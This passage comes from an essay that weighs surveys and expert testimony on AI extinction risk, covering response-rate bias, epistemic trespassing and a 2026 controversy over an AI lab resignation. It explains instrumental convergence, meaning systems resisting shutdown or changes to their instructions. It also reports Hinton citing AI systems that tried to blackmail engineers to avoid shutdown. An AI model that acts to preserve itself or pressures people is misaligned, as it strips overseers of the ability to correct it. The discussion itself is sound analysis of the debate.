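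Grace admits that people who work on AI safety were probably keener to take part, and a few wrote to check that their colleagues had received invitations. But only 10.3% of respondents said they were particularly interested in the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Even if all of them were concerned, removing them would leave about 33% concerned. AI Impacts also found that respondents who had given the subject little or no thought had a median estimate of 5%, the same as everyone else.

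This is good evidence that activists did not create the result. It is weaker evidence against a milder bias, in which researchers who feel vaguely uneasy about AI are slightly more willing to spend fifteen minutes on a survey about its future than colleagues who think the subject is silly. In 2024 AI Impacts asked people who had declined the survey for their reasons, but only twelve gave any. Two wanted to prevent effects they expected such research to have, namely campaigns to slow AI down and attention to long-term risks at the expense of "systemic problems". Those reasons fit the bias that skeptics suspect, but twelve answers are far too few to measure it.

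Differences in response rates between groups also seem to have had small effects. Women were about two-thirds as likely to answer as the average person invited and expected less extreme outcomes, good or bad, but they made up only about a tenth of the researchers. People who had studied in Asia as undergraduates were also less likely to answer, and those who did answer estimated higher risks, so correcting for this would raise the overall estimate.

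A public event at Harvard University is an example of strong self-selection. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the organisers asked the audience a question adapted from ESPAI before the talks. The median answer was between 40% and 60%, compared with 5% among the researchers. Some of the difference may come from changes to the question and two more years of progress in AI. But people who spend an evening hearing about extinction are clearly not typical, and there is little reason to expect such strong self-selection among researchers who answered an emailed survey about AI progress that paid $50.

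O'Donovan and colleagues did less to measure the bias in their survey. They assume some self-selection, because people interested in answering such questions are unlikely to represent the whole field perfectly. It isn't obvious whether this would raise or lower the 3%. Researchers who care about the social effects of AI might be more likely to answer, but they might also worry more about bias and jobs than about extinction.

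### The objections in Scientific American

Soon after the 2023 results came out, several researchers criticised them in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. The headline states the exaggeration as fact, but the line below it suggests only that the survey "may have been biased toward an alarmist perspective". The article's two main criticisms concern the survey's questions and its funding.

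Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), read the survey's questions and declined to take part. He objected that many of them came from an "AI-doomer" perspective, and that some told respondents to assume that machines will one day outperform people at everything. He thought almost any answer to such questions could support an alarming conclusion. He stayed out because he disliked the survey's concern with extinction, which is a small example of non-response bias.

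Dietterich is right about the assumption, but it affects the results less than he suggests. The three questions that mentioned extinction directly did not include that assumption, and their medians were 5%, 5% and 10%. It is also not true that almost any answer would have sounded alarming, since skeptics would have cited the survey if most researchers had answered 0%.

Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, regretted taking part in the survey. He complained about being asked to speculate about extinction without being told how it would happen. This is a weakness, because two people who both answer 5% may be imagining different disasters. But a question that specified one mechanism would miss all the others. Grace defends the survey in the article by saying that at least one survey should measure whether researchers consider existential risk a concern,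 even if they should be asked about other things too.

Margaret Mitchell, the chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, said that AI Impacts should have included conferences on AI ethics. Including them would change the results if ethics researchers worry mostly about discrimination and privacy, but adding a few small conferences to a list of 20,000 people could not move the median far. Mitchell had ignored her own invitation to the survey because she doesn't generally answer requests for work from strangers. She suspected that junior researchers with less email were more likely to reply.

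AI Impacts has received money from Open Philanthropy and Effective Altruism Funds. Both have supported the causes of effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good by evidence and reasoning and has funded much work on AI risk. Some researchers suspect that this funding influenced the survey questions. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communications researcher who studies effective altruism's campaigns, said that some people in AI dislike letting the movement set the agenda.

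Grace told the magazine that the criticism was hard to prevent, but that she had written one of the best pieces on the arguments against expecting extinction. She later wrote in the AI Impacts FAQ that money for this kind of work is easy to find, so her team has little reason to please any particular funder. Much of the money also went to respondents. She thinks it would be strange to spend $100,000 on reducing bias and then feel obliged to reintroduce it.

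Her point about the payments is persuasive, but her point about incentives is less so. A funder need not ask for a particular result if it supports people who already think extinction is an important question. Such influence would affect the choice of subject, and AI Impacts did choose to ask about extinction. Influence on the answers would be harder to hide, because the team published all its questions and registered its analysis plan in advance. Critics can also inspect the wording, which is a better test than checking who paid for the survey.

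*Visions, values, voices* (UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation, 2025) reports that the UCL survey received public money from UK Research and Innovation. O'Donovan and colleagues, who ran the survey, had opinions too. They write that work on AI safety has put speculative dangers ahead of more immediate ones, and they present their 3% as a "corrective". They chose to ask an open question about one main worry, which was likely to give any single danger a low score. None of this makes their data wrong, and someone who trusts the UCL team to report its answers honestly despite its views should trust AI Impacts to do the same.

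### Newer surveys

AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presents the results of the 2024 ESPAI, which Grace was still saying would come "soon" in October 2025. Its subtitle describes researchers' expectations as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". The survey had fewer respondents than the 2023 one, although AI Impacts calls it the largest of its time. The answers are about two years old, and the field has changed enormously since then. It would be wrong to cite them as a reaction to the incidents and mathematical breakthroughs of 2026.

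Skeptics often prefer a survey of 475 AAAI members, which O'Donovan and colleagues summarise, in which 76% said that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. This agrees with LeCun's view that language models are a dead end. But the 76% were judging only one route to powerful AI, and their answers don't imply that powerful AI is impossible or would be safe. LeCun himself is trying to build something better, and a researcher who expects his approach or another to succeed may be as worried as Hinton.

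Risk proponents can also quote the same members, 77% of whom prioritized designing systems with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit over pursuing AGI directly. But these members may have had in mind risks such as biased hiring tools or unreliable medical ones, rather than extinction.

The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament on threats to humanity, has taken a different approach with a standing panel. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes monthly surveys of computer scientists, economists, other experts and members of the public. Surveying the same panel repeatedly makes it easier to tell whether a change in the results comes from people changing their minds or from different people answering. The median expert expected AI to be comparable to a "technology of the century" by 2040. This is a forecast of AI's importance, and a technology can be that important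 without threatening human existence, as electricity was.

Even a careful organisation can easily misreport its own question, as the institute did with this panel. It asked experts what share of the panel would say in 2030 that AI most closely matched a scenario of rapid progress. The average answer was 23%, and the report at first presented this as the experts' probability that the scenario would come true. But these can differ. If all the experts were sure that progress would land somewhere between two scenarios, they might expect 23% of their colleagues to call it rapid, even if none of them gave the rapid scenario a 23% chance. A comment on *Introducing LEAP*, the online announcement of the panel, explains the mistake. The institute then corrected the report, and the commenter credited titotal with helping to get it corrected.

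*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported on 7 November that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI (the most advanced systems). Sandle presented this as a sign that unease has spread beyond a small group of safety campaigners. To use the figure as evidence about the field, readers would need to know who ran the survey, how they found respondents and how many people declined to take part. They would also need the exact answer options, because "slowing or stopping" combines people who want an extra month of testing with people who want a ban.

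In the 2023 ESPAI, 35% of those asked said that slower progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, while 38% preferred faster progress. Opinion may well have shifted sharply after the events of 2026, but these results can't be compared directly with the new figure. Grace and colleagues asked about AI progress in general, told respondents to assume that any change of speed would affect every project equally, and offered no option to stop. A researcher could want a slowdown that affected every project equally but oppose one that bound only her own country.

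### Accepting one response rate and rejecting another

AI Impacts defends ESPAI's 15% response rate as normal for a large survey of specialists, and criticises the UCL survey for a rate of 4%. The comparison is slightly unfair and exaggerates the gap, because the 15% includes everyone who entered any answer, while the 4% includes only the responses that the UCL team kept for its analysis. O'Donovan and colleagues report a rate of about 7.6%, which is the share of invited people who started the UCL survey. Only 5.3% finished it, while 14% of those invited to ESPAI reached the end, a rate about 2.6 times as high.

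Grace also complained that the UCL team had not made clear how it chose whom to survey, and had thrown out a fifth of the completed responses. The team answers most of this in its 2026 paper, where it describes the archive, the dates and the random selection, and explains that it left out people who had not ticked the consent box. AI Impacts may soon face criticism of its own latest survey, because Grace mentions tens of thousands of people who did not answer in 2024, which would put the response rate below 10%.

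A skeptic would be inconsistent if he dismissed ESPAI because 85% of researchers ignored it and then cited the UCL survey, which about 95% did not complete. He could consistently object to the questions instead, as O'Donovan and colleagues do. They say that asking researchers for the probability of extinction treats them as prophets and hides how uncertain they are. That objection would apply even if everyone had replied to ESPAI.

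A risk proponent would make the opposite mistake by defending a 15% response rate as adequate and calling the UCL result worthless because of its response rate. She would do better to accept both surveys, since the UCL result doesn't contradict anything she needs to believe. Some people who are sympathetic to worries about AI apply the test to their own side. A commenter on *Four mindset disagreements behind existential risk*, an essay on a forum for effective altruists, called a claim that rested partly on the AI Impacts survey misleading because the survey's response rate was about 17%. The commenter also warned against relying on researchers who work on long-term AI at OpenAI and DeepMind, pointing out that most specialists in the philosophy of religion believe in God, but that this doesn't show that most philosophers do.

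People can be selective in deciding which surveys to look for, before they discuss response rates. In July 2025 AlexChalk (2025), in *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?*, asked an online forum to recommend recent surveys "with a similar result" to ESPAI's 5%. The request was probably innocent, since anyone writing about a finding wants to know whether others have confirmed it, but a search for similar results leaves out surveys that disagree. A request for every recent survey of AI researchers would have included the UCL report, published four months earlier.

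Writers can also quote a survey correctly but overstate what it shows. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a proposal for a treaty, claims a "broad consensus in the field" that catastrophe from misaligned AI is a significant threat that people should address. As part of its evidence, it reports that 38% of ESPAI respondents gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, and it correctly includes the assumption about machines that surpass people at every task. But 38% is too few to be a consensus. A more suitable figure from the same survey is that 70% of those asked wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority than it has now. Opponents of the proposal could also cite the survey, since about 55% of those asked said that people's concerns about future risks from AI were almost entirely or to a large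 extent due to misunderstandings of AI research.

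## Whether AI researchers are qualified to judge the risk

Even a perfect survey of AI researchers would be a poor guide to the risk of extinction if they had studied the wrong subject. Risk proponents say that people who build AI have rarely studied how it might escape human control, and skeptics object that those who do study this have rarely built anything. Both complaints can be true, because no profession trains people to judge whether AI will cause human extinction.

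### What each kind of expert knows

For AI to cause extinction, someone would have to build a capable enough system, the system would have to act against people's interests, its owners would have to fail to stop it, and everyone else's defences would have to fail too.

People who build AI systems know what machines can do today, how training goes wrong and how fast the results are improving. Those inside the leading companies also see models the public hasn't seen. Most of them know much less about biology, warfare or government, and some have never read the arguments about loss of control. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Marcus (2026) makes a similar distinction about Jacob Coxon, who had spent about three years in total at OpenAI and Anthropic. Marcus dismisses the fear that humanity could be gone in five years, but he accepts Coxon as a witness to what people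 at the two companies are thinking.

Safety researchers study whether models deceive their testers or resist being shut down, and whether people could supervise a system smarter than they are. They have usually thought harder than anyone else about why an AI might act against its developers' intentions. But they have never had a superhuman system to study, so they can test their theories only on weaker ones.

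Experts outside AI research know about other parts of the problem. An economist can say whether competing companies are likely to cut corners, a psychologist can say how easily people are manipulated, and a philosopher can check whether the conclusion follows from the premises. But they tend not to know how neural networks learn, so they may reason carefully about a kind of AI that nobody is building.

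### Field's survey of 111 experts

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed AI experts to find out whether they know the ideas behind the warnings, and whether those who do are more worried. Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly authors from NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and about 10% replied. The list also included about 100 doctoral students, some 20 LinkedIn contacts and safety researchers from the Cambridge fellowship that paid for the survey. Of the 111 respondents, about two-thirds were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% worked on AI safety.

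Respondents rated their agreement with nine statements about AI, and their answers formed two clusters. In the cluster Field calls "AI as controllable tool", people who expected future AI to have no goals of its own tended to think that anyone could switch it off and that talk of catastrophe was overstated. They also wanted AGI sooner. In the other, "AI as uncontrollable agent", people expected advanced systems to develop drives for self-preservation and control, and gave more priority to safety research.

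The clusters are tendencies, and many respondents must have held views from both. For example, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, while 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated. If everyone answered both questions, at least a fifth of respondents agreed with both statements. Risk proponents and skeptics could therefore support their positions with figures that include some of the same people.

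Respondents also rated how well they knew eight technical terms, four from machine learning and four from AI safety. The most important safety term was "instrumental convergence", the idea that machines with very different goals would pursue some of the same subgoals. A system built to cure malaria and a system built to make money would both do better if they kept running, had more computers and could stop people from changing their instructions, so neither would need to hate people or enjoy power to seek these things. Bengio used this argument before the Munk Debate, and Hinton used it in a talk summarised in Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?*, citing AI systems that had tried to blackmail engineers to avoid a shutdown. A skeptic can accept the logic and still doubt that real systems will pursue any goal so single-mindedly, or that engineers will fail to build in limits.

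Only 21% of respondents knew instrumental convergence well or fairly well. Another 63% had either never heard of it or only heard of it, which leaves about 16% who knew a little. Field's abstract mistakenly gives 21% as the share who had "heard of" it, but that figure excludes people who knew a little or had only heard the name.

People who knew AI safety terms were less likely to be skeptical of the risk. Among those familiar with "scalable oversight", meaning ways to supervise systems more capable than people, 15% agreed that we can always turn off a badly behaved AI, compared with 41% of the rest. Of those who knew the term "instrumental convergence", 29% thought future AI would be a tool without goals, compared with 41% of the others.

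These differences are less impressive than they look. The correlation between knowing instrumental convergence and rejecting the claim that the risks are overstated was 0.23, so knowing the concept accounts for only about 5% of the variation in responses to that claim. Field nevertheless concludes that the link between familiarity and concern is strong. The groups were also small. About 25 people knew scalable oversight, so the 15% of them who trusted the off switch were about four people.

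Some of the link comes from how Field recruited respondents, since inviting people from a safety fellowship brings in some who both know the vocabulary and worry about the risk. The averages reported for safety researchers fit a group of only seven, and their average on the off-switch statement is so low that none of the seven can have agreed with it. If all of them knew scalable oversight, leaving them out would raise the 15% to about 21%, which still leaves a gap.

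### Whether knowledge produces worry

Field suggests that skepticism may come more from not knowing the research than from disagreeing with it. If so, the unworried majority in other surveys should count for less, just as a poll of doctors about vaccines would if most of them had never studied immunology. Field quotes Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who puts the chance of catastrophe at 99%, as saying that a software developer is not necessarily a cybersecurity expert. That is true, but cybersecurity experts learn from real break-ins, and no machine takeover has yet happened for anyone to study.

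The causation could also run the other way. A student who finds the danger frightening is more likely to read about it and pick up the vocabulary than one who finds it silly. The list of terms makes this more likely, because it included "coherent extrapolated volition", Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal that AI should do what humanity would want if people were wiser and better informed. Only 8% knew the term well or fairly well. Those who did had probably read Yudkowsky, and many of his readers already shared his fears. If respondents had been tested on the main criticisms of his work instead, the best-informed might have been the least worried.

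Failing to recognise a term is also weak evidence of ignorance. In the same survey, 43% of the experts had never heard of "empirical risk minimization" or knew only the name. It means choosing the model with the smallest average error on its training examples, which most of them presumably do in their work. And 51% agreed that advanced AI would develop drives for self-preservation, though most of them didn't know the term for that argument. One respondent read a cautionary passage and objected that it extrapolated naively from a graph, which shows that this person had understood at least part of the argument and had a reason for rejecting it.

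Field ran a small experiment on whether reading warnings about technology makes people more concerned about AI. Each respondent read one of four randomly chosen passages, three of them warnings about technology and one an ordinary magazine article about AI. Concern rose slightly, but too little to rule out chance. Only 87 people completed this stage, about 22 per passage, and each read for less than five minutes. An experiment this small and brief could have detected a large, sudden change of opinion, but not the slow effect of studying a subject for a year.

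The Harvard event is some evidence against the other reading. According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, nine of the 15 people who knew little about the subject gave a higher risk afterwards and none gave a lower one. Of the ten who called themselves experts, two lowered their estimates and nobody raised theirs. So hearing the case can make newcomers more worried. But there was no comparison group, and the speaker, Nate Soares, wanted to persuade the audience and helped to write up the results. An able speaker could also have persuaded newcomers even if the conclusion were false.

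In a better study, researchers would survey about 1,200 randomly chosen doctoral students in machine learning before they specialised. They would then randomly assign the students to three groups and pay them to take a term-long course on the case for AI risk, the best criticisms of it, or an unrelated subject. A year later they would survey everyone again, including those who had dropped out. Detecting a rise in the worried share from 40% to 50% would take about 390 students in each group. If the first two groups both became more worried than the third, knowledge of the debate would be the likely cause. If those two groups instead moved towards the views they had studied, the result would show that the courses persuade people, but not whether knowing more about the debate makes them more worried. The surveys could also show whether students who were worried at the start were more likely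 to choose safety work later. The study could identify what causes worry, but it would not show whether the worry is justified.

The much larger ESPAI survey fits neither reading well, because researchers who had barely thought about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines gave the same 5% median as everyone else. This group included people who chose an option that AI Impacts illustrated with "I can't remember thinking about this". Their numbers should have been lower if learning about the danger produces worry, or if worry leads people to the subject.

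Equal medians could hide real differences. People who have never considered the question may write 5% as a sensible way to say "unlikely", while those who have studied it might split between 0.1% and 30% and still have a median of 5%. Thinking about machines' social effects is also different from reading safety research, and ESPAI didn't recruit from a safety fellowship. Still, the result rules out the simple explanation that most researchers are calm because they are ignorant of the issue. It also counts against the claim that the 5% is the product of long reflection.

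### People who choose their field

Selection is much easier to see among full-time specialists. Before a 2026 summit on existential security, the organisers asked attendees to estimate the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100. The 59 who agreed to have their answers published in February gave a median of 25% and a mean of 34%. The lowest answer was 5%, the same as AI researchers' median answer to three of ESPAI's four questions in 2023.

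The attendees were leaders in work on AI safety and other threats to humanity, so they knew the arguments very well. They had also devoted their careers to the danger, and the organisers had invited them. Someone who had studied the same arguments and put the risk at one in a thousand was unlikely to be there. The organisers warned that the sample probably leaned towards people who already thought the risks deserved attention. The question also covered outcomes other than death, and one respondent put the chance of extinction itself below 10%.

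Suppose that 1,000 students read the case for AI risk carefully. A hundred conclude that the risk is 30% and go to work on preventing it, while the other 900 conclude that it is 1% and go to work on building AI. A survey of safety specialists would then give 30%, and a survey of builders would give 1%. The average across all 1,000 students would be about 4%, which neither survey would show. These numbers are invented, but the same problem arises whenever people's opinions of the risk influence which profession they join.

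Skeptics who discount the summit survey because of selection have to consider whether the people who build AI are a self-selected group too. Someone who believed that advanced AI would probably kill her children would be reluctant to spend her life improving it. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* mentions career selection as one reason AI researchers' estimates might be too low, but adds that knowing the technical difficulties could push the estimates up. When Hinton left Google and Coxon left Anthropic, each departure also slightly lowered the average level of worry among the staff.

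People who build AI can't be very strongly selected for believing it is safe, since many of them are worried. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, reports that over half of the 1,580 researchers in the 2024 ESPAI gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, and that most were academics. He adds that the heads of AI companies gave the same warnings before they had companies, and in some cases before they worked in the industry. Some of them went into AI because they feared it and wanted careful people to be in charge. Unusually worried people may therefore be more likely to work at Anthropic. Those who work on image recognition at a university may be unusually calm, or their choice of work may be unrelated to their views on risk.

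Self-selection doesn't show that either group is wrong. People presumably become epidemiologists partly because they worry about epidemics, and governments are right to listen to them. But epidemics keep happening, and an epidemiologist who always predicted disaster would soon have a bad record. Events don't correct specialists in extinction risk from AI in this way, so their initial opinions may last.

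### Epistemic trespassing

Many of these experts do what the philosopher Nathan Ballantyne calls epistemic trespassing when they talk about extinction. *Epistemic Trespassing* (Ballantyne 2018) defines trespassers as people who are competent in one field and pass judgment in another where they lack competence. Its leading example is Linus Pauling, who won Nobel Prizes for chemistry and peace and then told the public that huge doses of vitamin C could treat cancer. Medical researchers tested the idea and found that it didn't work.

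Ballantyne says an expert needs enough of a field's evidence to answer its questions responsibly and enough skill to interpret that evidence. Having credentials is not the same as having either. He also points out that many questions require evidence or skills from several fields. Explaining what killed the dinosaurs, for example, involves geologists, climatologists and palaeontologists. Whether AI could cause human extinction is clearly another such question. An expert who knows she has only some of the evidence and skills such a question requires has a reason to be less confident, unless she has a good defence of her confidence.

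Ballantyne considers three defences and thinks they rarely succeed. One is that the other field has nothing relevant to offer, as when an engineer dismisses everything philosophers have written about machines' goals. This is sometimes true, as Ballantyne would say of astrology, but recognising a worthless field from outside takes a lot of knowledge. Another is that evidence from the expert's own field settles the matter. If it did, it would be odd that competent people are still arguing, and the expert should be able to explain why they are.

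The remaining defence, and probably the most tempting, is that skills carry over from one field to another. Ballantyne describes a classic experiment, first run in 1908, in which boys shot at a target under water. Those who had learned how water bends light adjusted faster when the experimenters changed the depth. Knowledge can carry over, but these boys had learned a principle that applied to both tasks. Someone who is good at mathematics or clear thinking doesn't necessarily know a principle that applies to the other field, and those skills don't supply that field's evidence.

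He advises people to acquire the missing expertise or stop holding confident opinions, though he does not object to people investigating whatever they like. Experts can also make conditional claims. A computer scientist who says "if companies skip these tests, this kind of failure becomes likely" stays within her field, because she leaves it to others to judge whether companies will skip them.

Applied strictly, the advice not to judge questions outside one's own field would silence nearly everyone in the debate. The essay *Epistemic trespassing, or epistemic squatting?* also raises the objection that somebody has to decide where the fields begin and end. Each camp can draw the boundaries so that the other is trespassing. If AI safety is an established field, most machine-learning professors are trespassing when they dismiss it, but if the question belongs to machine learning, so are most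 safety researchers with a background in philosophy.

Levy and Varley offer a more workable test in *Mind the guardrails*. They think outsiders can justify trespassing on another field more often than philosophers have recognised, because outsiders often have relevant skills and evidence. But outsiders must also know how and to whom to defer, which involves taking existing opinions and the shape of the debate very seriously. One can check whether someone does this without first deciding which field the subject belongs to.

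### Hinton on politics and LeCun on society

Hinton's fears depend heavily on how people behave. Fortune (2023) reported that he told a conference in May 2023 that AI systems would learn to manipulate people from novels and from "everything Machiavelli ever wrote". Even if the machines couldn't pull levers themselves, he said, they could get us to pull them. He is well placed to say that a network can learn persuasive language from text, but how far persuasion can go against suspicious officials, rival institutions and locked doors is a question for psychologists and political scientists. He was also forecasting politics when he said in 2026 that Congress might have one year left to act. His mistake about radiologists came from similar overconfidence about how institutions respond to technology.

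Jensen Huang has challenged Hinton's standing as a forecaster, but Hinton is fairly modest about remedies. In 2023 he told an audience that he wished he had a simple solution and wasn't sure there was one. His warnings would be less open to the charge that he is speaking outside his expertise if he stated them conditionally. He could say, for instance, that if machines become more persuasive than any person, nobody should rely on an off switch that a person controls.

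LeCun strays at least as far outside his expertise in arguing the other side. His claim that machines won't want to dominate rests on a comparison of chimpanzees with orangutans, which is primatology, and his claim that engineers won't build AI they can't make safe is about companies and competition. Bengio has disputed the first claim, and LeCun's own complaints about leaky sandboxes count against the second. He defers to economists about jobs, as Levy and Varley would want. He could also defer to people who study industrial accidents when he predicts how careful companies will be.

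### Pinker and Yudkowsky

Steven Pinker, a Harvard psychologist, is among the most prominent skeptics from outside AI. In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026), he calls most doom scenarios "preposterous". He thinks he has the relevant knowledge and his opponents don't. In a statement that the economics blog Marginal Revolution published in *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023), he complains that discussions of human extinction from AI are cut off from evolutionary biology, cognitive psychology, sociology and "real AI".

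The origin of animals' motives is closer to Pinker's field than to LeCun's, so he can say with some authority that intelligence doesn't have to come with a lust for domination. But instrumental convergence doesn't assume a lust for domination. In the comments on *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker debate AI scaling*, an admirer of Pinker's books was sad that he had debated the subject for years without showing familiarity with that idea or with corrigibility, an AI's willingness to let people correct it. If the commenter was right, Pinker failed Levy and Varley's test on that point. The complaint dates from a 2022 debate, so anyone who repeats it should check his later work. *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (Pinker 2026) quotes and discusses a detailed scenario of AI takeover that Alexander helped to write.

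Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, has also attacked Pinker's record. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander (2026) recalls that in 2022 Pinker guessed that larger language models would go on failing at simple problems such as adding one trophy to two, which GPT-4 could do. Pinker argues that intelligence is not a single quantity that can keep growing, and that any intelligent system is good at some problems and bad at others. Alexander answers with psychological research on rats, primates and birds that found a general factor behind their various mental abilities. Pinker is a psychologist, and a reader can't tell from either man's profession who is right on this point.

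Other critics have attacked Pinker's scholarship in general. In 2019 Émile Torres, who then wrote about existential risk as Phil Torres, told readers in a Salon article not to assume that Pinker's work was reliable. The biology blog Why Evolution Is True called the article pugnacious and published Pinker's reply in *A response from Steve Pinker to Salon's hit piece on Enlightenment Now* (2019). A commenter on *Critique of existential threats chapter in Enlightenment Now* found Torres uncharitable but valued the tracing of quotations taken out of context. A misused quotation is a better reason to distrust an author than his academic field is, because anyone can check the quotation.

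Eliezer Yudkowsky has no degree and taught himself the subject. Skeptics like Michael I. Jordan, who discount worried people for not being engineers, would discount him too. Pinker's complaint in 2023 was partly about the "Rationality" community, which grew up around Yudkowsky's writing. Pinker accused its members of starting with a couple of assumptions and adding one dubious step after another. This criticism of their method would apply equally to a professor, and readers can assess it by examining the steps.

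By Ballantyne's definition, Yudkowsky's lack of a degree doesn't matter. He has worked on the control of advanced AI for more than twenty years and helped to create the field, so if anyone has its evidence and skills, he does. But the field has little evidence about superhuman machines, and he is still very sure of himself. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), an introduction he co-wrote, gives human extinction as the expected result of building superintelligent AI with anything like present methods. That conclusion also depends on how companies and governments will behave, and his work on AI doesn't qualify him to predict that any more than Pinker's work on language qualifies Pinker.

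Bensinger and colleagues also write that the three most cited living AI scientists, Hinton, Bengio and Ilya Sutskever, signed a warning about extinction. Citation count is a reasonable test, but Yudkowsky himself would do badly on it. A risk proponent who dismisses Pinker as only a psychologist but recommends Yudkowsky is demanding training in AI only when it is convenient, as is a skeptic who calls Yudkowsky an amateur but quotes Pinker on superintelligence.

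## Discounting experts for their money, employers and allegiances

Critics who can't fault an expert's training can still question who pays the expert, and in September 2026 people on both sides of the AI risk debate did so. Some skeptics said people warning of extinction were advertising their products, while some risk proponents said people dismissing the warnings were protecting their own products.

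### What a motive does to testimony

A statement is evidence for a claim only if the speaker is more likely to make it when the claim is true than when it is false. The likelihood ratio, which divides the first probability by the second, measures how strong the evidence is. Suppose a chief executive would call AI dangerous 90% of the time whether or not it was, because the warning attracts customers. The ratio is 1, so the warning shouldn't change a listener's estimate of the probability that AI is dangerous. A professor with nothing to gain might give the same warning 60% of the time if the danger were real and 20% if it weren't. That ratio is 3, enough to raise the listener's estimate from 10% to 25%.

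Testimony against the speaker's own interest can be stronger still. An engineer who would lose a fortune by speaking out might do so only 20% of the time if the danger were real and 2% if it weren't. He probably won't say anything, but if he does, a listener who had put the chance of real danger at 10% would raise it to about 53%, because he is ten times as likely to speak out when the danger is real.

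All these figures are invented, and the engineer's 2% is the most doubtful. His sacrifice shows that he believes what he says, but it doesn't make him better at forecasting. If engineers often become alarmed without good reason, the true figure might be 10%, which would cut the ratio to 2 and make him less informative than the professor.

A motive to say something regardless of the truth can make a statement worthless as evidence, but it doesn't make the statement evidence for the opposite. It is a mistake to decide that AI must be safe because companies profit from fear, or that it must be dangerous because a chip maker denies it.

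A speaker's motive also has no effect on the strength of an argument, such as LeCun's about leaky sandboxes. But people with a stake in the debate choose which arguments to mention, so a listener should look for the ones they left out.

### The September 2026 controversy

On 8 September, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent about three years there and at OpenAI working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. In a post reprinted in *The Men Who Will Destroy Humanity* (Osterhout, 2026), he accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". He also wrote that the people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang* (Bomey, 2026) quotes him as adding, "This is not a marketing stunt."

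Within five days the first post had 169 million views. In *I Agree With Jacob*, the blogger paddo (2026) compares this with about 6 million for Jan Leike's similar resignation from OpenAI in 2024, and credits the difference to Coxon's colleagues agreeing with him in public. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment research, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). Hubinger put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10%. His colleague Samuel Marks wrote that senior employees were generally the most concerned (Constantin, 2026, *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley*). Chivers reported that Paul Christiano, who had left OpenAI years before, saw a "meaningful risk" of losing control very soon.

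The dismissals began on 10 September, when Jensen Huang told a Goldman Sachs conference that people were talking so much about cybersecurity because the industry was about to launch products. "And what better way to create demand than to create a problem?" he asked. The same day, President Donald Trump told reporters that he had no concerns about extinction but was worried about losing the AI race to China (Constantin, 2026, *Trump waves off AI extinction fears, EU wants global rules*). A senior Pentagon official called the warning a "doom loop".

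On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay calling for slower AI development, an idea that more than 1,000 AI company employees had endorsed in July. The next day he told CNN that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed. Sam Altman of OpenAI also supported a slower pace. Neither went as far as Coxon, who had suggested that a temporary ban on improving models might be necessary. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta opposed a coordinated slowdown, according to ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026).

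Trump answered on 14 September that the idea of AI destroying humanity was "a HOAX", and that a "SICK conspiracy" was working against AI and data centres. ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026) also quotes him asking when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that could bankrupt them. That day he phoned Huang, who was on stage at a technology conference, and assured the audience that robots would not take over. Basu (2026), in *I am the Hoax Buster*, reports that Trump's adviser David Sacks had blamed the alarm on a well-funded "Doomer Industrial Complex". Sacks and his podcast co-hosts also suggested that the alarm was a coordinated "psyop" connected to the coming elections and competition from open-source AI.

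On 20 September Huang told CBS that there was a "0% chance" of the world ending by 2030. He said that the warnings made no sense to him coming from these people, "so they must be doing it for ulterior reasons", according to Hong (2026), in *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’*. He also said he didn't know what their motives were. Huang inferred a hidden motive from his assumption that the warnings were false, so he can't then use that motive as evidence that they are false.

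Trump didn't consider the obvious answer to his question, which is that executives who ask for rules that could ruin them may well be doing so because they are frightened. The rules might not ruin them, though, and the charges of marketing and regulatory capture are about whether they would.

### Marketing

The marketing charge is that a company that calls its product dangerous is boasting about how powerful it is. Skeptics disagree about whether this works. Huang thinks fear brings in customers, while LeCun told Forlini that warnings from Amodei and Altman were "the worst marketing campaign you can possibly imagine". Both could be partly right, because a warning might impress a bank that wants powerful software but put off a parent choosing a chatbot.

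It's also unclear whether talk of extinction raises or lowers Anthropic's value to investors. The company was planning to sell shares to the public when Coxon resigned. Investors pay more for a company with powerful technology, but less for one that the government might restrict or that employees call reckless. A critic who is sure that such talk raises the company's value should explain why.

Marketing is a poor explanation of Coxon's own warning. He told the news site Axios that he had left Anthropic after about four months, two months before his shares in the company would have become his to keep. He therefore had nothing to gain from raising its value. Someone who wanted the money and the attention could have waited two months and posted the same thing. Coxon did gain fame, and he planned for it. The *Wall Street Journal* published an interview with him 18 minutes before his first post,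 which paddo describes as an ordinary press arrangement. Planning the publicity shows that he wanted people to listen, as a sincere person with an alarming message also would.

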